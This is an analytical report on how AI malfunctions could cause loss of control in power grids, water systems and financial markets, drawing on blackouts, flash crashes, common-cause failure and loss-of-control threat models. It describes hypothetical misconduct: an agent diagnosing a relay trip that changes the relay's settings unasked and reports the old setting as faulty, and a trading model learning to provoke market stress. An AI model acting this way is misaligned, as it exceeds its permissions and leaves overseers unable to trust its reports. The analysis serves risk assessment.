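The radiologists were professionals, which weakens the otherwise reasonable expectation that professionals at their own work will do better than online workers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed support for the common belief that people rely most on machines when they are rushed. The biggest gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them and Beck and colleagues did not try, although an alarm that never appears is one of the main worries for infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues mention such errors in aviation and other monitoring work, but with older automation that did not use AI.

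### Errors that pass between machines

An error can also spread from one program to another without any person accepting it. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), researchers planted a traceable false statement in the instructions of the first of several cooperating AI agents, then measured what share of the agents had adopted it after each message. The error spread step by step when the agents worked in sequence. An agent that heard it from several others was more likely to adopt it. For instance, if one message has a 30% chance of persuading an agent, three messages have a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, unless something corrects the error early.

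Agents can also weaken or correct an error they receive. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used those responses to predict how badly errors would damage the final answer. Across six kinds of workflow, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured damage, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. This suggests that tests on single agents can help predict how errors will affect a whole group. But the tests used knowledge and reasoning questions, where a wrong answer has no physical effects. An agent connected to equipment would also have to deal with the effects of its own mistakes.

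*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) raises the concern that an agent's wrong judgement in a business process can become part of a cycle of execution, evaluation and new planning. Similarly, an agent that wrongly believes a power line is available may rely on that belief when it evaluates its own switching and plans the next step.

### Correcting the error in time

People or machines keep control of a process only if they can correct an error before the harm becomes irreversible:

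time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to irreversible harm

Suppose that opening the coupler overloads a line, and that protective equipment will disconnect the line after 15 minutes, starting a wider blackout. The operators need four minutes to notice the overload, five to agree on a remedy and three to carry it out, which leaves three minutes to spare. Now suppose that an AI system that sorts alarms ranks the overload alarm far down its list, and the operators take eight minutes to notice it. They then need 16 minutes and lose control, even though they are as skilled as before and choose the same remedy.

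When a failure unfolds in milliseconds, the same condition means that people cannot intervene. For example, a program that controls a large battery might send a command that will wreck equipment within 200 milliseconds. A person needs about that long just to press a button at an expected signal, and much longer to make sense of an unexpected one. An automatic limiter that detects the fault in 20 milliseconds, decides in 5 and opens a switch in 60 takes 85 milliseconds in total. People can still help control such a process by choosing the limiter's settings beforehand. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue that controllers who receive information too fast to react have to act on predictions, which are likely to be poor for a complex, fast AI system.

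A response must be fast, but a fast response can still be wrong. Deciding can also take longer than any plan allows for. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but put it off because the business depends on it or they have staked their reputations on it. Losing skills also slows people down. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it.

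### When separate systems share a defect

Operators usually guard against failures they can't correct in time by running several sites, so that if one fails the others carry on. Suppose ten sites each use an AI system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any given month. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail in the same month is (10⁻³)¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, which is negligible. If instead the sites share a model, and one in ten of each site's failures comes from a defect in the model that makes all ten fail at once, the probability is about 0.1 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁴.

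This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate systems fail together because they share a component. Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause beta, which here is 0.1. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, explains that the calculation assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. This is pessimistic for AI, because a defect in a shared model disables all ten sites only if the same trigger reaches all of them, such as a date, an unusual weather pattern or a faulty update. Nuclear engineers often use more detailed models for this reason. The simple model still shows why adding sites stops helping. Going from one site to ten reduces the probability of total failure only from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, and an eleventh site leaves it at 10⁻⁴.

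For copies of the same model, a beta of 0.1 may be optimistic. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of ten agents that used the same model to answer forecasting questions. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged about 0.68. By the standard formula, ten forecasters with a correlation of ρ are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones, here about 1.4. The group did no better than a single agent. When failures are rare, beta is roughly the correlation between two sites' failures, so a correlation of 0.68 would make the monthly probability of total failure about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison is loose because wrong forecasts are more common than control-room failures should be.

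Buying models from different suppliers protects a system less than one might expect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Overlapping training data may explain some of this agreement. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however differently they think, so the forecasting correlations are higher than the models' shared faults alone would produce.

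Computer code gives a cleaner test of shared errors, because a program either passes or fails. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common failure. In a larger test by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the gain in reliability expected from independent failures. A second supplier may still be worth paying for, but multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities would understate the chance that both fail.

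### Small chances over many years

A probability of 1 in 10,000 sounds reassuring, but much depends on how often people take the chance. If something has a probability p of going wrong each day, the probability that it goes wrong at least once in n days is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 3,650 days, a system that seems almost perfectly safe on any given day has about a 31% chance of failing within ten years. Over fifty years the chance is about 84%. The formula assumes that p stays the same, which is rarely true of software because operators fix defects after near misses and new versions introduce new ones.

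### Is loss of control only a matter of time?

Stix and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect it to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a malfunction would be enough to cause loss of control, either because economic and strategic pressure will lead people to give AI systems more permissions in more sensitive places, or because an advanced system will obtain such access itself. Solving misalignment would not remove the danger, since malfunctions unrelated to misalignment could still happen, and nobody can prove in advance that they won't. Every change in a system or its surroundings brings a new risk. They conclude that, unless the probability of a malfunction is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and society will very probably face loss of control eventually.

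The mathematics doesn't require a probability of zero. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the chances of loss of control in each year, given that it has not happened before. The chance of escaping forever is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, and if every p is below 1, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The risk can therefore exist every year without ever becoming a certainty, provided it shrinks fast enough. Three invented cases that all start at 1% a year show the difference:

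| Yearly chance of loss of control | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth every year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | 5% | Certain |

In the last case, loss of control is certain eventually, but the chance would take more than 10²⁹ years to reach 50%, so the eventual certainty has no practical importance. For planning, the chance over the next few decades matters more than the chance over all time.

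Stix and colleagues call a permanently safe world theoretically possible but highly improbable. They don't claim to have proved that loss of control is inevitable, and they use the precautionary principle to justify assuming the worst. They also think that strong safeguards could keep loss of control "suspended", perhaps indefinitely. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, in which a malfunction is enough to cause loss of control once society is vulnerable. If safeguards can contain a malfunction, estimating how often people lose control requires knowing both how often malfunctions occur and how often the resulting errors are accepted, spread and go uncorrected.

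Stix and colleagues' stronger point is that total risk may rise even while each system becomes safer, if pressure to deploy AI keeps adding systems and permissions. For example, if the chance of disaster per system falls by 10% a year while the number of systems grows by 20%, the total risk each year still grows by about 8% as long as it remains small. The sum of the yearly risks is then not finite, and they would be right. They don't estimate either rate.

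## What could a malfunctioning AI do to electricity and water supply?

Nobody outside the power and water companies can yet say how many AI systems they use, because even their regulators have no full list. In October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned the state's utility regulator to review the utilities' use of AI. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports his complaint that the utilities certainly use AI but the public cannot see how widely. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026), New York's Public Service Commission had ordered utilities a month earlier to report on their AI every six months, and one official described the technology's possible failure or misconfiguration as "a new risk category". The order covers gas and water as well as electricity (Walton, 2026, *New York audits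 utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*).

These inventories will probably miss some of the AI in use, because a utility can't report tools it doesn't know about. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without approval, such as a public chatbot that an engineer consults while troubleshooting.

### What AI does in the grid now

Most AI in daily use predicts or flags something. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, listed two current machine-learning tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts the charge left in batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. New York's utilities use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and handle customer service. Companies that own power plants use it to bid in electricity markets, predict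 when equipment will need repair and spot wildfires, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). That list also includes "plant operations", which could range from a dashboard to a program that controls valves.

Grid companies have begun to use language models and agents, mostly for work that involves a lot of reading. California's grid operator, CAISO, has added both to its outage management software. An operator may have 200 outages to evaluate, and Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a tool that picks out the few documents, and the paragraphs within them, that matter most. This is a modest job that involves no predictions, though DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* calls CAISO's move an "industry-defining leap". Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI agents to prepare data for studies of how new power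 plants would affect the grid. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that, by the supplier's own account, this cut about two weeks of manual work to hours. Conventional simulation software still does the physics calculations, and engineers make the final decisions.

Several more ambitious tools are still on trial:

- eGridGPT, a research assistant that NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents, combines a language model with simulations of the grid to advise control-room operators.
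- aLLarMa, from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, ranks control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English. In April EPRI (2026) was offering it free for testing.
- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing assistants that combine a language model with explicit knowledge of physics. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* gives the language models' habit of inventing answers as a reason for the design.
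- Argonne National Laboratory has a model that, in demonstrations, did grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026).

None of these operates a circuit breaker. Swissgrid's Optimizer, which activates balancing power by itself, has more authority than any of them. For now, a person usually has a chance to catch an AI error in a control room before it does harm. That may not last. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances to step in or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

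### How a grid fails

A grid stores very little energy, so if a power station stops, the remaining generators have to make up the difference at once from the energy in their own spinning parts. They slow down, and the frequency falls. At first it falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power and S the combined rating of the generators still running. H is the number of seconds for which their rotation alone could supply full output. Take a 60-hertz grid with 50,000 megawatts (MW) of generators running and an H of four seconds. Losing 1,000 MW lowers the frequency by 0.15 hertz per second, so reserves have a few seconds to respond. On an island with 2,500 MW running, losing 500 MW lowers it by 1.5 hertz per second. If the island's last defence, automatically cutting off some customers, starts at 59.3 hertz, the frequency gets there in less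 than half a second.

A power line that carries too much current heats up, stretches and sags, possibly into a tree. Devices called relays measure current and voltage, and trigger circuit breakers to disconnect a line or generator in danger. This protects the equipment, but the power the line was carrying immediately shifts to other lines. Suppose three parallel lines supply a district, and each can carry 100 MW and is carrying 60 MW. If one disconnects, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits. If a second disconnects, the last has to carry 180 MW, so its relay disconnects it too, and the district loses power even though every relay worked correctly.

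Grid companies therefore follow a rule known as N-1, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one component. The grid in the example survived its first loss. But after such a loss, a grid no longer meets the rule until someone restores the margin by starting a generator, rerouting power or cutting off customers. The rule protects the grid only if the operators know that the first line is out of service.

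The blackout that hit Puerto Rico on 31 December 2024 shows how a failure can spread through a grid. *Puerto Rico Blackout Traced to Loose Wiring* (The Rio Times, 2026) summarises the findings that the island's energy regulator adopted. At 5:23 a.m. a high-voltage cable failed at a switchyard on the south coast. The protection cleared the fault in 97 milliseconds, which should have ended the incident. But loose and corroded ground connections made the voltage sensors read zero for about two seconds, and relays disconnected four healthy lines. The power moved to smaller lines, and six minutes later one of them sagged into vegetation. Company records apparently listed its wire at more than twice its real cross-section, an error that the investigators date to 2007. Generators began to disconnect, the frequency dropped, and the automatic power cuts came too late, partly because old circuit breakers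 opened slowly.

No AI was involved, but two links in that chain were bad data, and AI tools depend on data. A model that learned from the company's records would have consistently overestimated what the thin line could carry.

### Where an AI error would enter

If a power company's demand forecast is too low, it may not have enough spare capacity when a plant fails. In the summer of 2026, demand on the systems of Arizona's two big power companies exceeded their forecasts for the year. Each tries to keep about 15% of its supply in reserve but had only about 10% left at the peak, as KJZZ's *Arizona utilities scramble to keep up* (2026) reports. The lights stayed on, but one of the companies, Salt River Project, was meeting a demand of 9,072 MW with roughly 10,000 MW of supply. The failure of a single 1,000 MW plant would have left it short unless its neighbours had power to sell. KJZZ does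 not report how the companies made their forecasts, and forecasts can be wrong without AI. AI adds a danger if neighbouring companies all use the same forecasting model, because a common-cause failure would leave them all short on the same afternoon, with no power to sell one another.

A wrong switching order can directly start a cascading grid failure, and people can issue one without AI or any error of judgement. *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* (Bleizeffer, 2026) describes a report that blames inadequate communication during maintenance projects for an outage the previous November, which cut off 250,000 homes and businesses and a coal-burning power unit. Maintenance is when the official picture of the grid differs most from its actual state. An AI switching assistant could catch such a mistake if it used the latest work orders, but would repeat it if it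 used the previous day's.

Hidden alarms are the hardest of the three to guard against. NLR's slides mention control rooms receiving 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, so operators already miss some. Software that sorts the alarms well would make the grid safer, but poor sorting would hide information that operators need to apply the N-1 rule.

### The blackout of August 2003

FirstEnergy, a power company in northern Ohio, lost the alarm software in its control room shortly after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003. No AI was involved. The operators' screens showed no sign of the failure. Within 40 minutes, the two computers that hosted the software had failed as well. Technicians restarted them just after 3 p.m., but the alarms did not come back, and the technicians did not ask the control room whether they had. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments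 set up to investigate, described these failures in its final report in April 2004.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major lines, all carrying less than their rated limit, sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Other companies and the operators' own colleagues phoned about odd readings, but the operators had no alarms, so for most of that hour they believed the grid was healthy. The regional coordinator, which oversaw several companies' networks, could not help much because its software for estimating the state of the grid was down for most of the afternoon. An engineer had fixed a data problem and forgotten to turn the software's automatic runs back on.

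Just before 4:06 a fourth major line disconnected, and after that nobody could have stopped the cascade. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, and 61,800 MW of demand had been cut off. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron (about 2.4% of the final total) before the fourth line disconnected would have prevented the blackout.

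The operators had an hour to correct the error between the loss of the first line and the point of no return. That was enough time to make the unpleasant decision to cut power to part of Cleveland, but they used it up detecting the problem.

The precedent fits AI closely, but an AI failure would be harder to detect. Engineers can catch a dead alarm system by sending a dummy alarm every minute and sounding a buzzer if it fails to arrive. An AI that ranks alarms would pass that test even if it placed the one important alarm on the fourth page, below a list of plausible ones. The screen would look busy and normal. To guard against this, a company would have to keep a few critical alarms, such as the loss of a major line, on a separate path that no model can reorder. This would cost little, and a developer of alarm software would have little reason to object.

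### When an agent does the investigating

An AI agent could cause a subtler failure while diagnosing a fault. Suppose a relay disconnects a power line and the company asks an agent to find out why. The agent has permission to read the relay's settings and, for its makers' convenience, to change them. It raises the current at which the relay trips, sees that the line now stays connected, and reports that the original setting was too sensitive. The report may be correct, but the line now has less protection, and nobody finds out until the next overload. In the earlier terms this is a malfunction, and it might be a mild misalignment, since the agent tried to stop the disconnections when its operators wanted to know their cause. The obvious remedy is to let the agent read settings and propose changes, while an engineer makes them.

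The electricity industry has started to write rules for such cases. In August EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, an effort by more than 25 founding members to agree on failure scenarios, levels of autonomy and guardrails for AI in power companies, with an open-source toolkit for judging whether a system is ready for use. Regulators, technology companies and grid operators are taking part. The announcement is not evidence that the rules work, and power companies are already moving from pilots to real use of AI.

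The existing rules also have a gap. Mandatory North American standards require power companies to control changes to important computer systems, and the companies check those changes against a record of the approved configuration. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, points out that a supplier can change how a tool behaves by updating its model, without altering anything in that record. The utility's change process may therefore miss the update, and earlier tests of the alarm sorter would no longer show how it behaves.

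### Water

Much less information is public about AI in water systems. Arizona's regulator has asked water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and New York's order will produce more detail. Pendleton and colleagues warn that if an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, "the power might go out and pipes run dry".

Water supplies fail more slowly than power grids because water companies keep treated water in tanks. Suppose a program misreads a level sensor as showing a full tank and stops the pumps. If the tank still holds twelve hours' supply, staff have up to that long to notice and restart the pumps by hand. That is much longer than the two seconds of false readings in Puerto Rico, and it makes a sudden collapse of a region's water supply unlikely.

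A program that controls the dose of a disinfectant could get it wrong while the pressure, flow and tank levels all look normal. The water company would then have roughly as long to catch the error as the water takes to travel from the plant to the nearest tap. Independent chemical sensors with fixed limits would catch most such errors, provided that the same AI does not also filter their readings. Water supply also depends on electricity for its pumps, so a long enough blackout would cause a water shortage whatever software the company uses.

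### The data centre on the other end of the line

AI and the grid depend on each other, as Pendleton and colleagues stress. Data centres accounted for about 5% of peak demand at Arizona Public Service in 2025 and about 7% in 2026. Their size is a bigger problem when grid companies cannot predict how they will respond to a disturbance. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, issued its highest level of alert about data centres. Grid models could not predict the response of 77% of the roughly 33,000 MW of data-centre demand it had assessed, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

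When the grid's voltage dips, data centres often protect their computers by switching to batteries and diesel generators. A single data centre can remove a whole town's worth of demand this way, so generation exceeds consumption and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes how data centres shed 3,000 MW within seconds in 2026 from PJM, the largest US grid operator. A software fault could have the same effect without a voltage dip, for example if a scheduling program stopped a very large training run all at once. An AI company could therefore disturb the grid through a malfunction in a system that has no connection to any grid control room.

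People who restart grids after blackouts worry that a blackout could also disable the AI they rely on. If the switching assistant runs in a remote data centre, operators may lose it or the telecommunications link to it. Running the model on the company's own computers, with backup power, avoids most of this risk, but the model will be somewhat less capable.

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes proposed standards for computing sites of 50 MW or more, which in October still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. The same month, a US emergency order authorised a power distributor to move large customers to their backup supplies if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Switching to backup supplies helps the grid, but it also means that cutting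 off the mains would not be enough to stop an AI running in such a building.

### Are saboteurs the greater danger?

Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) argues that the attention to AI is misplaced because people already attack power grids with simple tools. It cites two incidents in Germany shortly before its publication. Near the Jänschwalde power station in Brandenburg, attackers fired projectiles containing conductive material at extra-high-voltage lines, causing two short circuits and temporarily shutting down a generating unit. Police found more than ten devices at the site. Hours later, an attack on a substation near Cologne disconnected five generating units with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW. Investigators had not established who was responsible or whether the attacks were connected.

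Deliberate attacks have so far been a greater threat to the electricity supply than AI malfunctions. Attackers choose where and when to strike, while the place and time of a malfunction are a matter of chance. Besides damaging equipment physically, attackers have reached control rooms through computers. In December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. No AI malfunction has caused a blackout of comparable size. On the present record, a utility that can afford to address only one of the two threats should buy fences, spare transformers and better passwords.

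It is less convincing as an argument about how bad things can get. The wider supply remained stable after the loss of 4,200 MW near Cologne. In Ohio, without any attack, three lines in contact with trees led to a loss almost fifteen times as large. The Wyoming outage, which the report put down to poor communication, cut off slightly more customers than the Ukrainian hackers did. Reserves and the N-1 rule work against sabotage much as they work against lightning, because operators usually see at once what they have lost. They work badly when operators have wrong information about the state of the grid. Wider use of AI in the tools that provide this information could make such errors rarer or more common, and the evidence does not yet show which.

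Utilities don't always have to choose between protecting against sabotage and protecting against software malfunction. A saboteur who brings down one power line does far more harm when faulty software has hidden the loss of another. Sending alarms to operators through a channel that no AI model can reorder helps in both cases, while a higher fence around a substation doesn't correct an outdated diagram of the grid.

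## What could a malfunctioning AI do to banks and financial markets?

Stock markets let software trade faster than people can follow long before anyone connected a language model to a power grid, so finance has more experience with automated accidents. Two of the best documented, from 2010 and 2012, involved programs far simpler than today's AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These futures follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that kept its sales at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators, reconstructs what followed.

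The program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the volume sells 900. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though no more investors want to buy. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

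In preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the S&P 500 was down 4.35% for the day at 2:40 and 8.58% at its low a few minutes later. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Duffy (2010) testified to the Senate for CME Group, the exchange's owner, that the market reopened at 1056.75 and climbed to 1097 within three minutes. The fund company's program was still selling during most of that recovery.

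Some individual shares fell even further. Many automated traders had stopped trading when prices moved beyond their own safety limits, which left so few serious buy orders that some shares sold for a cent. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, but they did not cancel sales at half price.

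The event may have been partly an attack. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader near London, with manipulating the same futures that day by placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of manipulation in 2016. People still dispute how much the manipulation contributed to the fall, but the programs amplified the fall whoever started it.

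### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a technician failed to update one server. According to the SEC's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but the eighth never received it. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter it relied on and did not retest Power Peg.

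When the market opened, the old function began processing customers' orders and kept going. Knight's system turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. The prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

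Knight had a warning 89 minutes before the market opened, when its systems began sending staff e-mails that named Power Peg. Nobody had designed the 97 e-mails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. No software enforced the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. The staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

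This was a pure malfunction, and a modern AI tool checking the installation might well have prevented it. The rules were already adequate, because the SEC had required brokers since 2011 to have automatic limits that block orders above a set amount of capital. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). It merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

### Selling that causes more selling

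Knight's software ignored the price, so its errors did not feed on themselves. The flash crash did. Falling prices made traders sell, which lowered prices further. If a fall of 1% causes sales that lower the price by another g%, and each further fall has the same effect in proportion, an initial fall of d grows to

d / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. With g at 0.5, a 1% fall becomes 2%. At 0.8 it becomes 5%, and at 1 or above it continues until something outside the loop stops it.

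No new prices appear during a trading halt, so programs that react to prices have nothing to react to, and people have time to check whether their data are right and come back as buyers. The recovery from the 2010 flash crash is good evidence that halts work, because the price rose while the large seller was still selling. But a halt has to cover everyone. When individual firms switched off their own programs during the crash, they withdrew buy orders that the market needed.

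US exchanges have since tightened their halts. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and such halts occurred on four days in March 2020. Halts are less effective when prices fall for a good reason. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after big news.

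### How much AI do financial firms use?

Financial firms use a lot of AI, mostly in the back office. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the most common uses at the pilot stage or beyond were automating internal processes (79%) and displaying data (75%). Three quarters of the UK firms covered by the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) were already using AI, though that figure is now old.

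The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* finds that trading firms, by contrast, use the more autonomous systems for research, coding and surveillance, and that fully autonomous trading is not yet the main use. Firms find it hard to predict what such systems will do and to limit them in a changing market. The Bank expects that firms may rely on the systems more directly if they start to outperform older models in tests. In the 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, expects finance to move quickly towards agents that devise and carry out trading strategies.

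### Many firms, one model

Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each holds enough that selling out would lower the price by half a percentage point. If one fund sells after a fall of 1%, another after 2%, and so on up to 10%, a 1% fall makes only one fund sell, and the selling stops with the price down 1.5%. If all ten rely on the same model and it recommends selling at 1%, the same fall makes them all sell and the price ends up 6% down, even though no fund has acted recklessly by its own standards.

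AI systems at different firms could cause a common-cause failure simply by forming the same view of the market and trading on it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats this as a central worry. It cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) survey in which market participants named herding and market concentration most often as a risk of generative AI in capital markets. These answers reflect industry concern and don't establish how likely the risk is. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, has pointed out that AI could also make portfolios less alike by letting fund managers tailor them to each client.

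Investors herd even without AI. In the autumn of 2022, British pension funds using similar borrowing strategies had to sell government bonds as prices fell, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) links part of a recent rise in French government borrowing costs to hedge funds cutting back their positions. Spillovers to other markets were limited. AI would add to this herding, and regulators want to know by how much.

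### Can trading agents learn to act alike?

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs with private information about an asset learned to trade by trial and error. Although the programs could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than true competitors would, which kept their profits higher. Under some conditions, they did this by watching the price and punishing any program that traded too much. Under others, early losses made them too cautious, and because they all learned in the same way, this shared flaw was enough to produce what looked like collusion.

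These were simple learning programs. Hansen and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists, tested language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), using a laboratory game in which each player gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier players did. The models relied mostly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people do, although instructions that stressed maximising profit could induce them to herd. The result is reassuring about herding by imitation, but the players in the game each get a separate hint, whereas ten banks that send the same news report to the same model may all get the same hint back. The forecasting agents that shared one model, and often its errors, are closer to the banks' situation.

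The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are working on a more realistic test, Project Logos. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market while central bankers watch how they behave. The Bank of England's July report describes the design but gives no results. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports on a letter in which the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and cited its scenarios and simulations.

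The Bank has also raised the possibility that an autonomous model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. This would be misalignment if the model's owners wanted only ordinary profits. It would be hard to prove, because a program that sells heavily in a falling market looks much the same whether it is causing the panic or reacting to it.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes Breeden as saying that a human in the loop for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". The Bank of England is considering switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. The 2010 crash suggests that covering the whole market is important, because turning off only the AI traders could remove most of the buyers if AI traders had by then become most of the market.

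### Agents that move money

The July report describes payments as an area where more autonomous AI is already advancing quickly. It cites IMF work on a mismatch between AI systems, whose outputs are probabilistic, and payment systems, which must give the same definite result every time. An agent that pays the right supplier 99.9% of the time would still send about a thousand of every million payments to the wrong place.

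AI agents that manage people's savings could cause a bank run. Such an agent might reasonably move its owner's money out of a bank that seemed about to fail. If a popular model misread a news story about a healthy bank, many agents could act on the mistake within minutes. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, mostly through ordinary online banking. The bank failed the next day. It couldn't call in its loans overnight to repay depositors, and a healthy bank couldn't either.

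### Why finance recovers, and when it doesn't

Failures in financial markets can be easier to contain or reverse than failures in physical infrastructure. An exchange can delete share trades, which are entries in a record, or close altogether. The New York Stock Exchange closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then reopened, whereas a power grid can't stop for 15 minutes while engineers investigate a fault. Unlike a water company, which can't create water, a central bank can create cash when firms run out. It can lend them the cash or use it to buy the assets they are desperate to sell, as the Bank of England did in 2022.

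Both of the old accidents showed the limits of these protections. Exchanges cancel trades only if the price was clearly wrong, because the person on the other side usually acted in good faith. On the day of Knight's failure, the New York exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of the loss stayed with Knight. Payments are harder to reverse. A bank transfer through CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments, is final once it has gone through, and money that an agent sends by mistake may be in a criminal's account abroad within hours.

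To get an emergency loan, a bank needs time and collateral, meaning assets it can pledge for the loan. Silicon Valley Bank had assets, but it could not get enough of them to the Federal Reserve before it ran out of cash. If AI agents withdrew deposits at night or on a weekend, a bank would have even less time.

Central bank lending cannot fix some failures, such as an outage at a single AI supplier that banks' payment services depend on. The Bank's 2025 paper cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which interrupted banking and payment services, as an indication of what this could look like. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that the Bank drew the same lesson from recent outages at Microsoft and Google. An agent that corrupted a bank's account records and their backups would be worse still, because wrong transactions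 are easy to cancel only when someone has a correct list of the right ones.

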